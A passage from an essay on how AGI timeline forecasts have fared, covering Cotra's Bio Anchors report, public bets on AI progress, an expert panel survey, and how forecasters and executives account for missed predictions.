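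Forecasters inside the AI safety movement have also predicted AGI too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a report, known as Bio Anchors, that put AGI around the 2050s. Scott Alexander examines what went wrong with it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

Cotra derived a date for AGI from how much computation it would take to train one and how fast the industry's supply was growing. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, took about 10²³ basic operations to train. If, hypothetically, AGI needs 10³³, the supply must go through ten tenfold increases. At one tenfold increase in effective supply every three years, AGI arrives after 30 years, in 2050, while at one every year and a half it arrives in 2035.

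The effective supply of computing power depends partly on better algorithms, which let a company get more out of the same chips. Cotra used the only available study of how fast algorithms were improving, and its estimate was much too low. Alexander finds that most of her other assumptions were impressively accurate, but he thinks the date she forecast was about twenty years too late.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, which she attributed mostly to further thought and conversations, not to events. One of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure had shaped both dates, since a date in the 2050s sounded respectable in 2020 and an earlier one did two years later. Alexander doubts this because Cotra had only one study of algorithms to choose from. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update changed several other parts of the model, so she must have had some freedom in choosing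 them. Outsiders cannot settle the question, but Lifland's move toward his colleagues' dates raises the same worry.

Strictly speaking, neither Cotra's report nor *AI 2027* has failed, because AGI hasn't arrived. Alexander is comparing Cotra's forecast with newer ones.

### Bets

Both sides of a bet have to agree on a date and a test beforehand. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who was proud of his betting record, bet that no AI would reliably get A's on his exams before 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on his midterm. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had raised false alarms for decades, but that GPT-4 was the real thing.

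People who expect fast progress can be bad judges of their own bets. In 2022 Alexander bet that within three years AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly, such as a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder. Three months later he announced that he had won, but he withdrew the claim after readers objected that the pictures weren't good enough. He eventually won with a model released in 2025.

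The stakes of a bet can also mislead people about how sure somebody is. In 2017 Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Since $100 invested at 5% above inflation would grow to about $189 by then, Yudkowsky can expect to profit if he puts the chance of doom above about 6%, though promising to repay double might suggest he thinks doom more likely than not. Harold Camping's followers, who chose $5 now over $500 in a month, had to be far more certain.

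The writer Freddie deBoer has offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that AI will not meaningfully disrupt the economy by February 2029. DeBoer set a long list of conditions and agreed that he would lose if even one of them failed. Those terms are generous to Alexander, although a condition could fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What a panel of experts expects

Individual forecasters become famous partly because they have striking views. The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions). According to Lee, the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms top professionals across non-physical work for no more than five times what people cost. In the survey published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

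These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the panelists' ordinary medians. If a panelist gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, for example, their conditional median is the date by which the overall chance reaches 40%. Their ordinary median, the date by which it reaches 50%, comes later. Comparing the panel's 2050 with Kokotajlo's medians therefore understates the disagreement.

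The panel's milestone is also more demanding than an automated coder or AI researcher, because it includes the cost. The panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, before most of the year's mathematical results and six months before METR's report, so their next answers will be more informative. If the experts still say 2050 after such a year, they should explain why none of it mattered, just as a forecaster whose date has passed should explain the miss.

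### Who explains their mistakes

Greenblatt, Patel and Cotra all explained why they changed their minds, while Musk gave a new date and Amodei narrowed an old claim. Incentives are the obvious explanation for this difference. Researchers and writers on AI depend on a reputation for good judgment, and their readers will look up old forecasts. A chief executive who promises AGI too early may still attract investors and staff, and seldom suffers for being wrong.

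But this comparison covers only a few people, and they differ in other ways. People who are inclined to admit mistakes may also be more inclined to publish probabilities, in which case being graded in public didn't make them honest. Executives also have lawyers and shareholders, which gives them a reason to say less about errors. An executive who says nothing about a missed date may still have become much less confident.

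Executives may also be better forecasters than their explanations suggest. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated that progress, and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

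Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, counts himself among those who underestimated the pace of AI progress. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but his forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 turned out too low. This error is fairly easy for him to admit because it makes his main argument look stronger.

AI Forecast Ledger gives a much worse impression of company leaders. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and counted only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each had a miss. The two results are compatible because Todd judges forecasts by how far off they were, while the ledger records only whether they came true on time. An executive whose six-month forecasts come true after a year gets a good mark from Todd and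 a miss in the ledger every time.

Neither one can show how often AI forecasts come true. The Ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most. Its 20% success rate is also based on only five cases, and would rise to 50% if the three other forecasts that were on track in September all succeed.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists only failed and open forecasts, so its success rate is zero by design. Some of the failures are debatable. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, which is compatible with a 49% chance that it wouldn't come. Mark Zuckerberg's entry describes one of Meta's goals. Yudkowsky's entry for 2021 quotes a calculation about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, and gives no year for reaching it.

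Finding a real success rate would require grading every dated AI forecast from a fixed set of sources, as Karnofsky did for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The result would still leave out forecasters who quietly stopped mentioning a date. Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. By 2005 he was arguing that nobody could put a number on the date. We only know he changed his mind because both statements happen to survive online.
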